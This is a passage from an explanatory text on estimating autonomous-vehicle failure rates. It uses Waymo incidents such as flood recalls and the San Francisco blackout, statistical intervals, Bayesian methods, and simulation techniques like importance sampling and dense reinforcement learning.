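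Regulators often begin with little more than a list of failures. When NHTSA opened an investigation into single-vehicle crashes and possible traffic violations by Waymo's fifth-generation system, it knew of 22 incidents, including 17 crashes, from mandatory crash reports and public sources. In the school-bus recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* lists 12 citations and no collisions. Like the Austin camera counts, neither list includes the encounters the cars handled correctly.

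Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the organisation with the most complete exposure data often has an interest in the result. They want the operator to disclose its definitions and assumptions, though they do not conclude that outsiders should ignore its figures. For encounter counts, that would mean publishing the search rule along with the totals for each city and month. An outside engineer could then check the count by applying the rule to a sample of recordings.

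### Why miles are often the wrong denominator

Dividing counts by the mileage that operators publish works fairly well for hazards found all along the road, but it fails for scenarios that the vehicles meet only in certain places or at certain hours.

In November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after incidents involving emergency vehicles and construction sites. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in every state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Its cars no longer encountered freeway lane closures but kept adding miles in the cities. If a company in that position had mishandled ten freeway lane closures in 50 million miles, its rate would be 0.2 per million miles. Another 50 million miles on city streets would cut that rate to 0.1 with no change in the software, while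 the rate per closure encountered would stay the same.

The hour of the day matters in a similar way. If a car meets 200 stopped school buses over 180 school days, each with four bus hours, it meets one every 3.6 bus hours. Averaged over every hour of the year, the rate is one every 44 hours. An operator that used the yearly average to staff its remote assistance desk would have far too few people at three in the afternoon.

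A fleet average also hides differences between cities and between vehicles. If half the vehicles have 380 encounters each in one city and the other half have 20 each in another, 95% of the encounters happen in the first city. This is useful to know before deciding where the vehicles may drive.

Multiplying separate averages can mislead too. If a tenth of a fleet's driving is on fast roads and the fleet meets 1,000 flooded lanes a year, multiplying gives 100 flooded lanes on fast roads, which is correct only if fast roads flood as often as other roads. A highway underpass may flood much more often. ISO 21448, a safety standard for hazards that can arise without a malfunction, distinguishes the condition that triggers a hazard from exposure to the scenario in which the hazard can cause harm. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that developers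 who rely on exposure in a safety argument have to account for the connection between the two.

### The flooded-road recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Salado Creek swept the car away, and crews recovered it four days later. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that another empty Waymo had to be rescued from high water in the city on 4 April, which the filing's chronology omits.

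A car can float away without hitting anything, so a strict count of collisions could leave out the loss of the whole vehicle. For this scenario, an operator should record losses of control in water as well as collisions.

On the day of the April 20 event, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving when and where there was an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, all of which had received these interim limits. Waymo was still developing the final remedy, and NHTSA's letter of May 11, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), required an amended report describing it.

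Nine days later, more than one Waymo got stuck in floodwater in Atlanta. A weather station there measured 4.27 inches of rain in two hours, according to AccuWeather's *Multiple Waymos drive into Atlanta floodwaters, marking second incident in a month* (2026). Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the streets had flooded before the official flash flood advisory went out (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). The company used such alerts as one of several inputs. The interim limits evidently did not keep every car out of the water.

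One of the newspaper's journalists, Rachael Knudsen, rode in a Waymo that got stuck three times in one trip. It first got stuck in a flooded church parking lot, which the recall's wording about "higher speed roadways" would exclude. Then, by her account, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. In San Antonio the car had detected the water and slowed, so the two failures may have different causes. A correction that made the car stop for water it recognised would not help if it failed to detect the water. "The car meets standing water in its path" is a reasonable functional scenario for both cities, but engineers would want to record separately whether the software detected the water.

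Waymo reopened to the public in San Antonio in September. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reported new software to detect floodwater better and alerts that responded faster to heavy rain. The update may be part of the final remedy, but it does not by itself show that Waymo has completed the recall.

The next widely reported flooding incident happened in San Francisco on 18 November. The city centre received 2.31 inches of rain that day, compared with 2.6 inches in an average November, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Mayor Daniel Lurie said that at least five Waymo cars had become stuck on flooded streets, and the company paused its Bay Area service. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes cars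 that blocked intersections because they seemed "unable (or unwilling)" to drive through water. These cars may have stopped short of deep water, as the recall required, but stopping in the middle of an intersection is still a failure, and an operator should count it separately from driving into the water.

These dates show why calendar time and mileage are poor measures of exposure to floods. Waymo's fleet drives over 4 million miles a week, or more than 50 million in a 13-week summer. Miles driven in a city where no street floods don't test how the cars handle standing water. The number of flood failures per million miles therefore falls all summer and then jumps with the first big storm, even if f has not changed. School holidays similarly add miles with few or no encounters with stopped school buses.

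A better denominator is the number of flooded lanes the cars encountered. If an operator cannot get this count from its logs, it could use the hours its cars spent on the road during heavy rain. Either measure must account for cars the company withdrew from service. San Antonio had no public service for five months, and on the morning of 18 November Waymo had already reduced its Bay Area fleet before pausing the service.

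On 23 November, with more storms in the forecast, Waymo paused its Bay Area service again at 4 a.m., this time before the streets flooded. The pause protected passengers and kept the roads clear for emergency crews. But parked cars don't encounter floodwater, so a week without flood incidents in the Bay Area would be no evidence that the September software works.

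## Estimating the failure probability from road driving

An operator that has counted its encounters can estimate f by dividing the number it mishandled by the total, and r by dividing accidents by vehicle-years. Suppose the cars in the invented example meet the scenario 1,000 times in five vehicle-years, mishandle it 50 times and have 5 accidents. Then f is 5%, c is 10% and r is 1 accident per vehicle-year. Another five vehicle-years of identical driving might produce two accidents or nine, so each estimate needs an interval around it.

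### Intervals for small counts

The binomial model describes a count out of a known number of encounters. If each encounter has the same probability f of going wrong, independently of the others, the chance of exactly k mishandlings in N encounters is:

P(k) = N! / (k! × (N − k)!) × f^k × (1 − f)^(N − k)

The Poisson model describes a count over a stretch of driving and does not require the number of encounters. If accidents happen independently at a constant rate r, the chance of exactly k accidents in T vehicle-years is:

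P(k) = e^(−rT) × (rT)^k / k!

An exact 95% interval contains the rates that fit the count reasonably well. Its upper limit is the rate at which a count this low or lower would have a 2.5% chance, and its lower limit is the rate at which a count this high or higher would have the same chance. For example, if there are no mishandlings in 100 encounters, the upper limit f solves (1 − f)^100 = 0.025, which gives 3.6%.

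| Events counted | f, if they are mishandlings in 100 encounters | r, if they are accidents in 5 vehicle-years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.6% | 0 to 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.03% to 5.4% | 0.005 to 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.6% to 11.3% | 0.32 to 2.33 |

Even with five events, the average result for the invented scenario in both columns, the interval for r covers a sevenfold range. One accident in five vehicle-years gives an estimated rate of 0.2 per vehicle-year, but the true rate could still be 1. Zero accidents in the same five vehicle-years would rule out a rate of 1.

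The crash probability c is usually harder to estimate than the mishandling probability f, because only mishandled encounters provide evidence about it. If the car mishandles 50 of 1,000 encounters, f lies between 3.7% and 6.5%. If 5 of those 50 end in a crash, c could be anywhere from 3% to 22%.

For counts above about 30, Kalra and Paddock use a simpler approximation, in which the 95% interval for a count x is x ± 1.96√x. Estimating a rate to within 20% therefore requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, events. The lower the accident rate, the longer a fleet takes to record that many: 1,000 vehicles would need 35 days at one accident per vehicle-year, and almost five years at one accident per 50 vehicle-years.

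### The rule of three and a fifty-fold improvement

An operator often needs to show only that a rate is below some limit. Kalra and Paddock give the formula for a record without failures:

C = 1 − R^N

R is the probability of getting through one mile, or one encounter, without a failure, and C is the confidence level. If p is the failure probability, R is 1 − p, and 95% confidence requires (1 − p)^N = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for small p:

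p ≈ 3/N

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table's limits for zero events are slightly higher, about 3.7/N, because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for error at the upper end.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% means a clean record this long would have at most a 5% chance of occurring if the true rate were above the limit. It is not the probability that the rate is below the limit.

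Suppose the operator in the invented example wants to cut its crash rate from one per vehicle-year to one per 50 vehicle-years. Each vehicle has 200 encounters a year, so the operator can have at most one crash in 10,000 encounters, compared with one in 200 before. By the rule of three, it needs about 30,000 crash-free encounters to show this. That takes 150 vehicle-years of driving, or 55 days for 1,000 vehicles and 15 years for a ten-vehicle pilot.

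Software that only just meets the target would probably fail this test. It would average three crashes in 30,000 encounters, with a 5% chance of having none. Software twice as good as the target would pass 22% of the time, and software ten times as good would pass 74%.

If one crash occurs, the operator needs about 47,000 encounters in total, or 87 days, to support the same claim. It should choose this longer test, which allows one crash, before testing starts, because an operator that plans for 30,000 encounters and extends the test after a crash gets a second chance to pass. Software exactly at the limit would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

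Counting mishandlings is quicker. If c stays at 1 in 10, the target allows one mishandling in 1,000 encounters, and 3,000 clean encounters would be enough. The fleet of 1,000 vehicles has that many encounters in five and a half days. But c may not stay at 1 in 10, since a correction could remove the mild mistakes and leave the dangerous ones. If c were 22%, the top of the earlier interval, the operator would need about 6,500 clean encounters. Road data on c accumulate slowly, but simulation can add evidence.

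### RAND's 275 million miles

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock applied this kind of calculation to all of a vehicle's driving. They used US human drivers in 2013 as the benchmark and assumed that every mile carries the same independent chance of failure. They also treated the human rate as exactly known, which reduces the mileage required.

| What the driving has to show, with 95% confidence | Fatalities (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
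|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The vehicle's own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figures in the bottom row are for a test with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With a 50% chance, the fatality figure would be about 5 billion miles.

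Kalra and Paddock imagined a test fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, covering about 22 million miles a year. The fleet would need 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles and around 500 years to drive 11 billion. They concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving alone before putting the vehicles on sale.

Waymo's 270 million driverless miles exceed every mileage in the injury and crash columns and are close to the smallest in the fatality column, 275 million. But 275 million miles is enough only if nobody dies and the vehicle stays the same throughout, and Waymo has changed its software and added cities. At its present pace of about 200 million miles a year, Waymo would take 44 years to drive 8.8 billion miles.

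The amount of driving required also depends on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for individual components. At that level, 64 million fatality-free miles would be enough instead of 275 million, and the invented scenario would need about 6,900 crash-free encounters instead of 30,000.

On a safety mailing list in December 2025, Derek Jones criticized the RAND study for making simplistic assumptions and not connecting its numbers to human accidents. The second complaint is mistaken, since all three benchmarks are rates for human drivers from US statistics. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini's (2025) reply on the list, agreed that it is normally wrong to assume an unchanging vehicle and environment, but defended the calculation as a check under the best possible conditions. If a company has driven too little to support its claim even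 under those conditions, the claim is too optimistic.

The invented scenario needs far less driving than a claim about all fatal crashes because its accidents are more common. One accident in 50 vehicle-years is 40 per 100 million miles, about 37 times the human fatality rate. The mileage required is about three divided by the accident rate, which gives 7.5 million miles, about 1/37 of the mileage needed for fatal crashes.

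The operator can reduce the mileage further by sending cars where the scenario is common. If they meet it every 25 miles instead of every 250, 30,000 encounters take only 750,000 miles. The easy and difficult versions of the scenario must occur in the same proportions as in ordinary service, or the estimate will not apply there. An operator cannot use this method for fatal crashes because they have too many causes.

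The smaller test covers only this scenario, and even here it provides little evidence about deaths. If 1 in 100 of the scenario's accidents is fatal, the target rate means one fatal accident in 5,000 vehicle-years. Showing that directly would take 15,000 vehicle-years, or 750 million miles, without a fatal accident.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Developers have inspected a car's design and tested its parts, and they would not have put it on the road without some confidence in it. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge. Before the road test, an assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. These probabilities are called the prior, and the assessor updates them with the test results.

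When a test produces few failures or none, the answer depends heavily on the shape of the prior. Assessors often choose a mathematically convenient curve, which can add assumptions that nobody has justified. Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor has to state only two beliefs:

- The developers had an engineering goal, a failure rate ε, and there is a probability θ that they achieved it before road testing began.
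- The failure rate cannot be lower than some floor, because a tyre can burst however good the software is.

Many priors fit these beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim. For a record without failures, that prior puts probability θ on a failure rate of exactly ε and the remaining 1 − θ on a rate just above the claimed limit p. After N clean miles, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is:

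θ(1 − ε)^N / [θ(1 − ε)^N + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^N]

Before any driving, this equals θ. A vehicle that meets the goal would probably drive without a failure, while one just above the limit becomes less likely to do so as the miles accumulate. Driving without a failure therefore raises the probability that the vehicle meets the goal.

In Zhao and colleagues' main example, the developers aim for a fatality rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and the assessor wants 95% confidence that the vehicle is at least as safe as a human. Reaching that confidence takes 69 million fatality-free miles, a quarter of the RAND figure, if the assessor believes beforehand with 90% confidence that the vehicle meets the developers' goal, and 476 million miles if that prior confidence is 10%.

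The table adds two more priors and applies the same formula to the invented scenario, where the goal is one crash in a million encounters, a hundredth of the limit of one in 10,000.

| Prior belief that the goal is met | Fatality-free miles needed | Crash-free encounters needed | Days for 1,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 52,000 | 95 |
| 50% | 273 million | 30,000 | 54 |
| 90% | 69 million | 7,500 | 14 |
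| 95% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A 50% prior gives almost the same answer as the rule of three. With a 95% prior, the assessor already has the required confidence and the vehicle doesn't need to drive. This is consistent, but the argument then depends on the reasons for the prior instead of the road test. Strigini writes that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on prior confidence.

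A strong prior needs evidence from another source. Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car without machine learning, so that engineers can verify it by conventional methods. An earlier version of their work, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), describes justifying strong enough priors for autonomous vehicles as an unsolved problem. If the previous release mishandled a scenario once in 20 encounters, a 90% belief that the next release crashes less than once in a million encounters would be hard to defend. The 10% row seems a more sensible starting point, and it requires more driving than the rule of three.

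The method also does not let an assessor claim a failure rate below the engineering goal, however far the vehicle drives without failure, because the stated beliefs give no reason to trust a lower rate.

A single failure greatly increases the mileage required. Suppose the claim is a fatality rate below 4.12 per billion miles and one death has occurred. The exact Poisson limit requires 1.15 billion miles, while the conservative method requires 3.88 billion even with the 90% prior. The conservative figure is higher because the worst prior now places the good vehicle at the floor, the lowest fatality rate the prior allows, which Zhao and colleagues set at one in 10^15 miles. A vehicle that safe would almost never have had the accident. Setting the floor at one in 10^12 miles would reduce the requirement to about 2.2 billion miles, and it is hard to see how anyone could use evidence to choose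 between the two floors.

After a software update, how much the old miles count depends on how certain the assessor is that the new version is no worse. In another of the paper's examples, a vehicle with the 90% prior has driven 69 million clean miles when the developer releases a new version. If the assessor is completely certain, the new version needs no further driving. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million clean miles of its own, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure is more than the original version needed, because the strong prior belief applied only to that version.

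A record of steady improvement doesn't solve this problem. The 2019 paper fitted reliability-growth models, which extrapolate a trend in failures, to data on 528 human takeovers of Waymo test cars over 51 months. The models were useful for planning tests, but if the latest update departed from the trend, they would not reflect the change until the next failure.

In *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, Popov (2025) objects to any method, including the conservative one, that uses a single average failure rate. Suppose the system mishandles 1% of school-bus encounters in daylight and 41% at dusk. If a tenth of encounters happen at dusk, f is 5%. In winter the share at dusk might rise to 30%, which would raise f to 13% with the same software.

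Popov would estimate a separate failure probability for each condition from the whole fleet's data, then combine them according to where and when a particular car drives. This suits a scenario that each car meets 200 times a year, since the fleet would have enough encounters to divide among the conditions. His demonstrations use invented numbers because the public accident databases he examined lacked the necessary detail.

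### Mishandlings that nobody reports

All of these calculations assume that someone notices every failure. A collision usually leaves damage, and US operators have to report many collisions. A mishandling without a collision may leave only the car's own recording, which no one may have reason to watch if the software did not register a mistake. A media report revealed the Atlanta school-bus incident, and bus cameras revealed the Austin violations. A cyclist whom a robotaxi narrowly misses usually has no camera running. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes a CNN investigation that found close calls with cyclists and pedestrians, which crash statistics leave out.

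During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, traffic lights went dark and Waymo cars stopped in the road. The event allows a rough comparison between public reports and the operator's records. The news article *wtf happened to waymo during the blackout* says that callers to 311, the city's non-emergency line, filed 20 reports of Waymos impeding traffic between 4:30 p.m. and shortly after 10 p.m. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes.

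That is one complaint for every 80 stoppages. The ratio only approximates the detection rate, because one caller may have seen several cars and a two-minute stop may have bothered nobody. But anyone relying on complaints would have badly underestimated the problem. The count of stoppages took time to become public. In January, Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) described the company as tight-lipped in its public remarks to state regulators.

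If observers catch only a fraction d of mishandlings, a record with no reports gives a limit on f of 3/(dN) instead of 3/N. With 30,000 encounters and d = 1/80, the limit rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 125. An outsider who does not know d cannot calculate a limit.

Missing reports also make f look too low and c too high. Suppose 1,000 encounters include 50 mishandlings, 5 of which end in a crash. An outsider hears of all 5 crashes, but only 5 of the other 45 mishandlings. The system then appears to mishandle 1% of encounters and crash in half of those, when the true figures are 5% and 10%. The estimated accident rate is still correct because the two errors cancel, but the outsider would think mishandlings are rarer and more likely to end in a crash than they are.

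An operator can check whether its log search misses mishandled encounters by having people review a random sample of the encounters the search classed as correct. If they review 300 and find no mishandling, the rule of three puts the missed share at no more than about 1%. To support a claim of one mishandling in 1,000 encounters, they would have to review at least 3,000.

### Failures that come in clusters

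The San Francisco outage also violated the assumption that encounters are independent. A substation fire cut power to about a third of the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived together that a backlog built up, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

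Waymo's product director, Chinmay Jain, told a city hearing that the cars had few problems early in the blackout, The Voice of San Francisco reports. The trouble came in the evening, as more cars sent requests for help. If remote staff can answer 100 requests an hour, cars wait only briefly when 80 arrive, but when 150 arrive the backlog grows by 50 every hour, even though each car behaves as before. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were also blocking others. One car's chance of getting stuck therefore depended on what the rest of the fleet was doing.

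Waymo says its confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages. An estimate of f from those outages would have been far too low for this one, no matter how many dark signals it included.

Many cars probably stopped more than once, so the number of stoppages is not the number of cars. Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, puts the Bay Area fleet at more than 800. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, refers in *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently confusing stoppages with cars. It also reports that people had to retrieve Waymo vehicles manually at least 63 times, and that one vehicle delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

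The 1,600 stoppages and 7,000 crossings come from one evening in one city. Treating them as 8,600 independent encounters would give an estimate for f of 18.6%, with a 95% interval from 17.8% to 19.4%. Even if the two counts did not overlap, this interval would be misleadingly narrow, because the next outage could easily produce 2% or 50%.

A better approach is to count the events that caused the failures. Take 40 mishandlings in 40 vehicle-years, an average of one per vehicle-year:

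| How the 40 mishandlings occurred | Independent events | 95% interval for mishandlings per vehicle-year |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | 40 | 0.71 to 1.36 |
| In four outages, ten in each | 4 | 0.27 to 2.56 |
| In a single outage | 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |

The estimate is the same in every row, but the interval is far wider when the failures share a cause. Even these intervals are too narrow, because they assume that every future outage would affect the same number of cars. A storm can also be a shared cause. The several robotaxis that Engadget reported stuck on flooded San Francisco streets in November 2026 were all in the same storm, and the construction-zone encounters on Highway 101 in KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) may also have had a common cause.

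Clustering weakens the rule of three as well. If encounters come in groups of ten that all go well or all go badly, 30,000 crash-free encounters count as only 3,000 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure probability rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Adding cars helps little if they all meet the same conditions. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles accumulates 150 vehicle-years in 55 days, which might all fall in a dry summer, while a fleet of 150 takes a year and drives through every season.

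Waymo has since changed the procedure that caused the backlog. Jain told the hearing that the company can now inform the whole fleet of a regional outage, so cars do not need to contact remote staff at each dark traffic light. If this works, it removes one way for cars to fail together, though a damaged phone network or blocked roads could create others. Ordinary driving without an earthquake can't show that robotaxis can handle one, and Philip Koopman argued after the blackout, in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), that regulators should now require some proof that they can.

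## Estimating the failure probability from simulation and near misses

A simulator lets an operator repeat a scenario thousands of times without endangering anyone. The simplest method, Monte Carlo simulation, is to draw simulated encounters in the same proportions as in real traffic and count the crashes.

The target in the invented example is one crash in 10,000 encounters. The relative standard error of a count of k crashes is about 1/√k, so estimating this rate with a standard error of 10% requires 100 crashes, or about a million simulation runs. A 95% interval of ±10% requires 384 crashes, or 3.8 million runs.

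Researchers at Stanford and the truck developer Torc Robotics needed just over 26 hours to run 2,000 simulated highway manoeuvres on a cloud machine priced at $1.20 an hour (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026, *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*). At that pace, a million runs would take one machine a year and a half and cost about $16,000. An operator could rent many machines and afford this for one scenario. An event a thousand times rarer would need a thousand times as many runs, which would cost about $16 million for every software release.

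### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024) named this problem in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. Safety-critical events are so rare, and driving involves so many variables, that most of the data contain very little information about those events. Koopman's heavy-tail argument depends on how many kinds of rare event there are, whereas Liu and Feng consider the shape of the distribution inessential because rarity in a complex environment is enough to cause the problem.

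Rarity affects training as well as testing. A neural network learns in small steps, each based on the average of corrections computed from a batch of examples. If only 1 example in 10,000 is informative, a batch of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, and the step is mostly noise. Liu and Feng prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the variance of this average is at least 10^r times what it would be if the program ignored the uninformative examples, where the rarity r is −log₁₀ of the informative share. When 1 example in 10,000 is informative, r is 4 and the variance is at least 10,000 times as large.

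Collecting only crashes would not solve this. Liu and Feng explain in an earlier version, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), that the network also needs near misses in which the car avoided the crash, to learn what to do as well as what to avoid.

The problem also gets worse as the system improves. In the invented example, 1,000 vehicles produce 10,000 mishandlings a year, which is plenty to learn from. If a correction reduces f from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000, the same fleet produces only 200 a year.

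### Importance sampling

Engineers can save runs by simulating difficult encounters more often than they occur, then correcting for it. Let P(x) be the probability of encounter x in real traffic, and let I(x) be 1 if the car crashes in it and 0 otherwise. The crash probability is:

p = Σ P(x) × I(x)

Suppose the simulator draws encounters from a different distribution, q(x). Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

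p = Σ q(x) × [P(x) / q(x)] × I(x)

The ratio P(x)/q(x) is the weight W(x). After N runs drawn from q, the estimate is:

p ≈ (1/N) × Σ W(xᵢ) × I(xᵢ)

If the simulator produces a kind of encounter 500 times as often as real traffic does, each simulated crash in such an encounter counts as 1/500 of a crash.

Suppose that in 1 of every 1,000 encounters with a stopped school bus, a child steps out from behind the bus at dusk. The car crashes in 10% of these hard encounters and never in the ordinary ones, so p is 1 in 10,000. The engineers make half of the simulated encounters hard, which gives each hard one a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. In 2,000 runs they should see about 1,000 hard encounters and 100 crashes:

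p ≈ 100 × 0.002 / 2,000 = 1/10,000

The standard error is just under 10% of the estimate, so 2,000 runs give about the same precision as a million ordinary runs. Without the weights, the engineers would report a crash probability of 5%, which is 500 times too high.

Suppose they have overlooked that in 3 of every 10,000 ordinary encounters, low sun behind the bus blinds the cameras and the car always crashes. The true crash probability is then about 4 in 10,000. The estimate depends on whether any of these cases appears among the roughly 1,000 ordinary runs, each of which has a weight of about 2.

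| Crashes in ordinary runs | Chance | Estimate of p | Compared with the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 1 in 10,000 | A quarter |
| One | 22% | 11 in 10,000 | 2.7 times |
| Two or more | 4% | 21 in 10,000 or more | At least 5 times |

About three times in four, the engineers would report 1 in 10,000 with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 1.2 in 10,000, and the true value would be far outside that interval. The method is unbiased because occasional large overestimates balance the frequent underestimates, but someone who runs it once will probably get an underestimate.

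The engineers could find this weakness with the rule of three. A thousand ordinary runs without a crash show only that ordinary encounters crash less than about 3 times in 1,000, a limit 30 times the reported estimate. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 ordinary runs, still far fewer than a million. More runs would not help if the simulator could not produce low sun at all.

Weights become harder to control in longer drives because each weight multiplies together one factor for every altered action. If engineers make a car ten times as likely to swerve at each of six moments, a crash that follows six swerves has a weight of one millionth. Crashes that follow fewer swerves have much larger weights, and a few of them can determine the whole estimate. As Liu and Feng noted in 2022, the variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables, so most methods of this kind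 could handle only short scenes with few other road users.

### Dense reinforcement learning

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) made importance sampling practical for longer and busier drives. The method used a neural network trained to select when a nearby vehicle should make a dangerous move, which vehicle should make it and with what probability. The rest of the time, traffic behaved as it does in recordings of human drivers. This limits the number of altered actions and keeps the importance weights manageable.

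Training such a network is also subject to the curse of rarity. The researchers therefore deleted every moment without a realistic chance of a crash and joined the rest, which is why the method is called "dense". In one demonstration they removed 80.5% of the simulated drives entirely and 99.3% of all time steps. A network trained on the full data made no progress.

In their basic experiment, a simulated automated car drove 400 metres along a two-lane highway. In natural traffic it crashed about once in 6.3 million drives, and estimating that rate to within 30% took 190 million drives. In the trained traffic, the same precision took 91,000 drives on average, about 2,100 times fewer. Across all their experiments, the researchers report that testing was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

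Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the trained traffic as in natural traffic, but the testing needed fell by a smaller factor. The crashes in the trained traffic had unequal weights, and a crash with a tiny weight adds little information. Reaching the same precision therefore took about 290 crashes in the trained traffic, compared with about 30 in natural traffic.

Feng and colleagues also encountered a badly chosen sampling distribution in practice. When they trained the network on traffic it had generated itself, crashes became more frequent during training, which looked like success, but the weighted estimate of the crash rate was too low. They avoided this by collecting the training data with a separate, fixed policy.

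Feng and colleagues call their method "unbiased" because it has the same expected result as the natural simulation. If the simulated drivers brake later than real ones, or the simulated car sees better than the real one, both methods will give the same wrong answer. The accelerated method will reach it 2,100 times faster, but more computing will not correct it.

### Searching for failures in a truck planner

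Warner and colleagues tested whether search methods developed on simple driver models also work on commercial software. They ran a truck's planner, the part that chooses its path, in a simulation where a car cut in ahead. The simulator added small random errors to the car's position before passing it to the planner, and these errors grew with distance. For a car 50 metres ahead, the standard deviation along the road was 2 metres.

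In 2,000 Monte Carlo runs the truck never hit the car, whereas a textbook driver model crashed in 40% of its runs. The researchers then tried two ways to find errors that would cause a collision.

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to choose the errors. The program loses points if a run ends without a collision and loses more for using errors that are unlikely under the noise model. After training, it caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs, at a computing cost of about two cents per collision, but tended to repeat similar failures. Diffusion-based failure sampling starts from random error sequences, keeps the most dangerous 30%, trains a generative model on them and repeats the process. It produced only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and came from much more plausible errors. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid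 the car, and the researchers attributed the other five to the planner.

Both success rates measure how well the search program finds collisions, not how often the truck crashes, so a better program would raise them without any change to the truck. Warner and colleagues do not weight the collisions to estimate their frequency, although the paper's title includes "importance sampling". Only the Monte Carlo runs give direct evidence of frequency, and applying the rule of three to them gives an upper bound of about 1 in 670 on the collision probability per cut-in.

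Even that limit applies only to the assumed errors. Warner and colleagues deliberately chose large ones, as an upper bound for a sensor that meets its specification. But their model calculates the probability of each moment's error separately, so it assigns an extremely low probability to an error that lasts several seconds. Real errors can persist, as when a persistent mismatch caused Waymo's software to misjudge the towed pickup in Phoenix.

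The search is still useful to the engineers fixing the planner. When the researchers moved the cut-in five metres closer or farther away, the trained program caused a collision in all 200 runs. They also extracted the typical error patterns from the failures, and replaying these patterns reproduced the collisions. They have not yet investigated whether the same patterns would make the truck collide on a road.

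### A crash rate for Autoware

An independent assessor may want both a list of failures and a crash rate. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate test for each. The Behavioral Competency Test puts the car through set situations, which it passes or fails. An earlier version, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), refers to a "Driver Licensing Test". The Driving Intelligence Test uses importance sampling to estimate a crash rate over whole trips.

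*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulation of the University of Michigan's Mcity test track. Autoware passed 6 of 14 competencies, and a single collision was enough to fail one. It failed the unprotected left turn with 7 collisions in 273 runs, and hit a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk in 78 of 99 runs. These proportions are not collision rates on real roads, because the researchers deliberately included many high-risk cases.

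The trip-based test does give a crash frequency. From about 3,500 laps of a simulated route, Liu and colleagues estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times their figure for human drivers. For a robotaxi driving 50,000 miles a year, that rate would mean about 150 crashes per vehicle each year.

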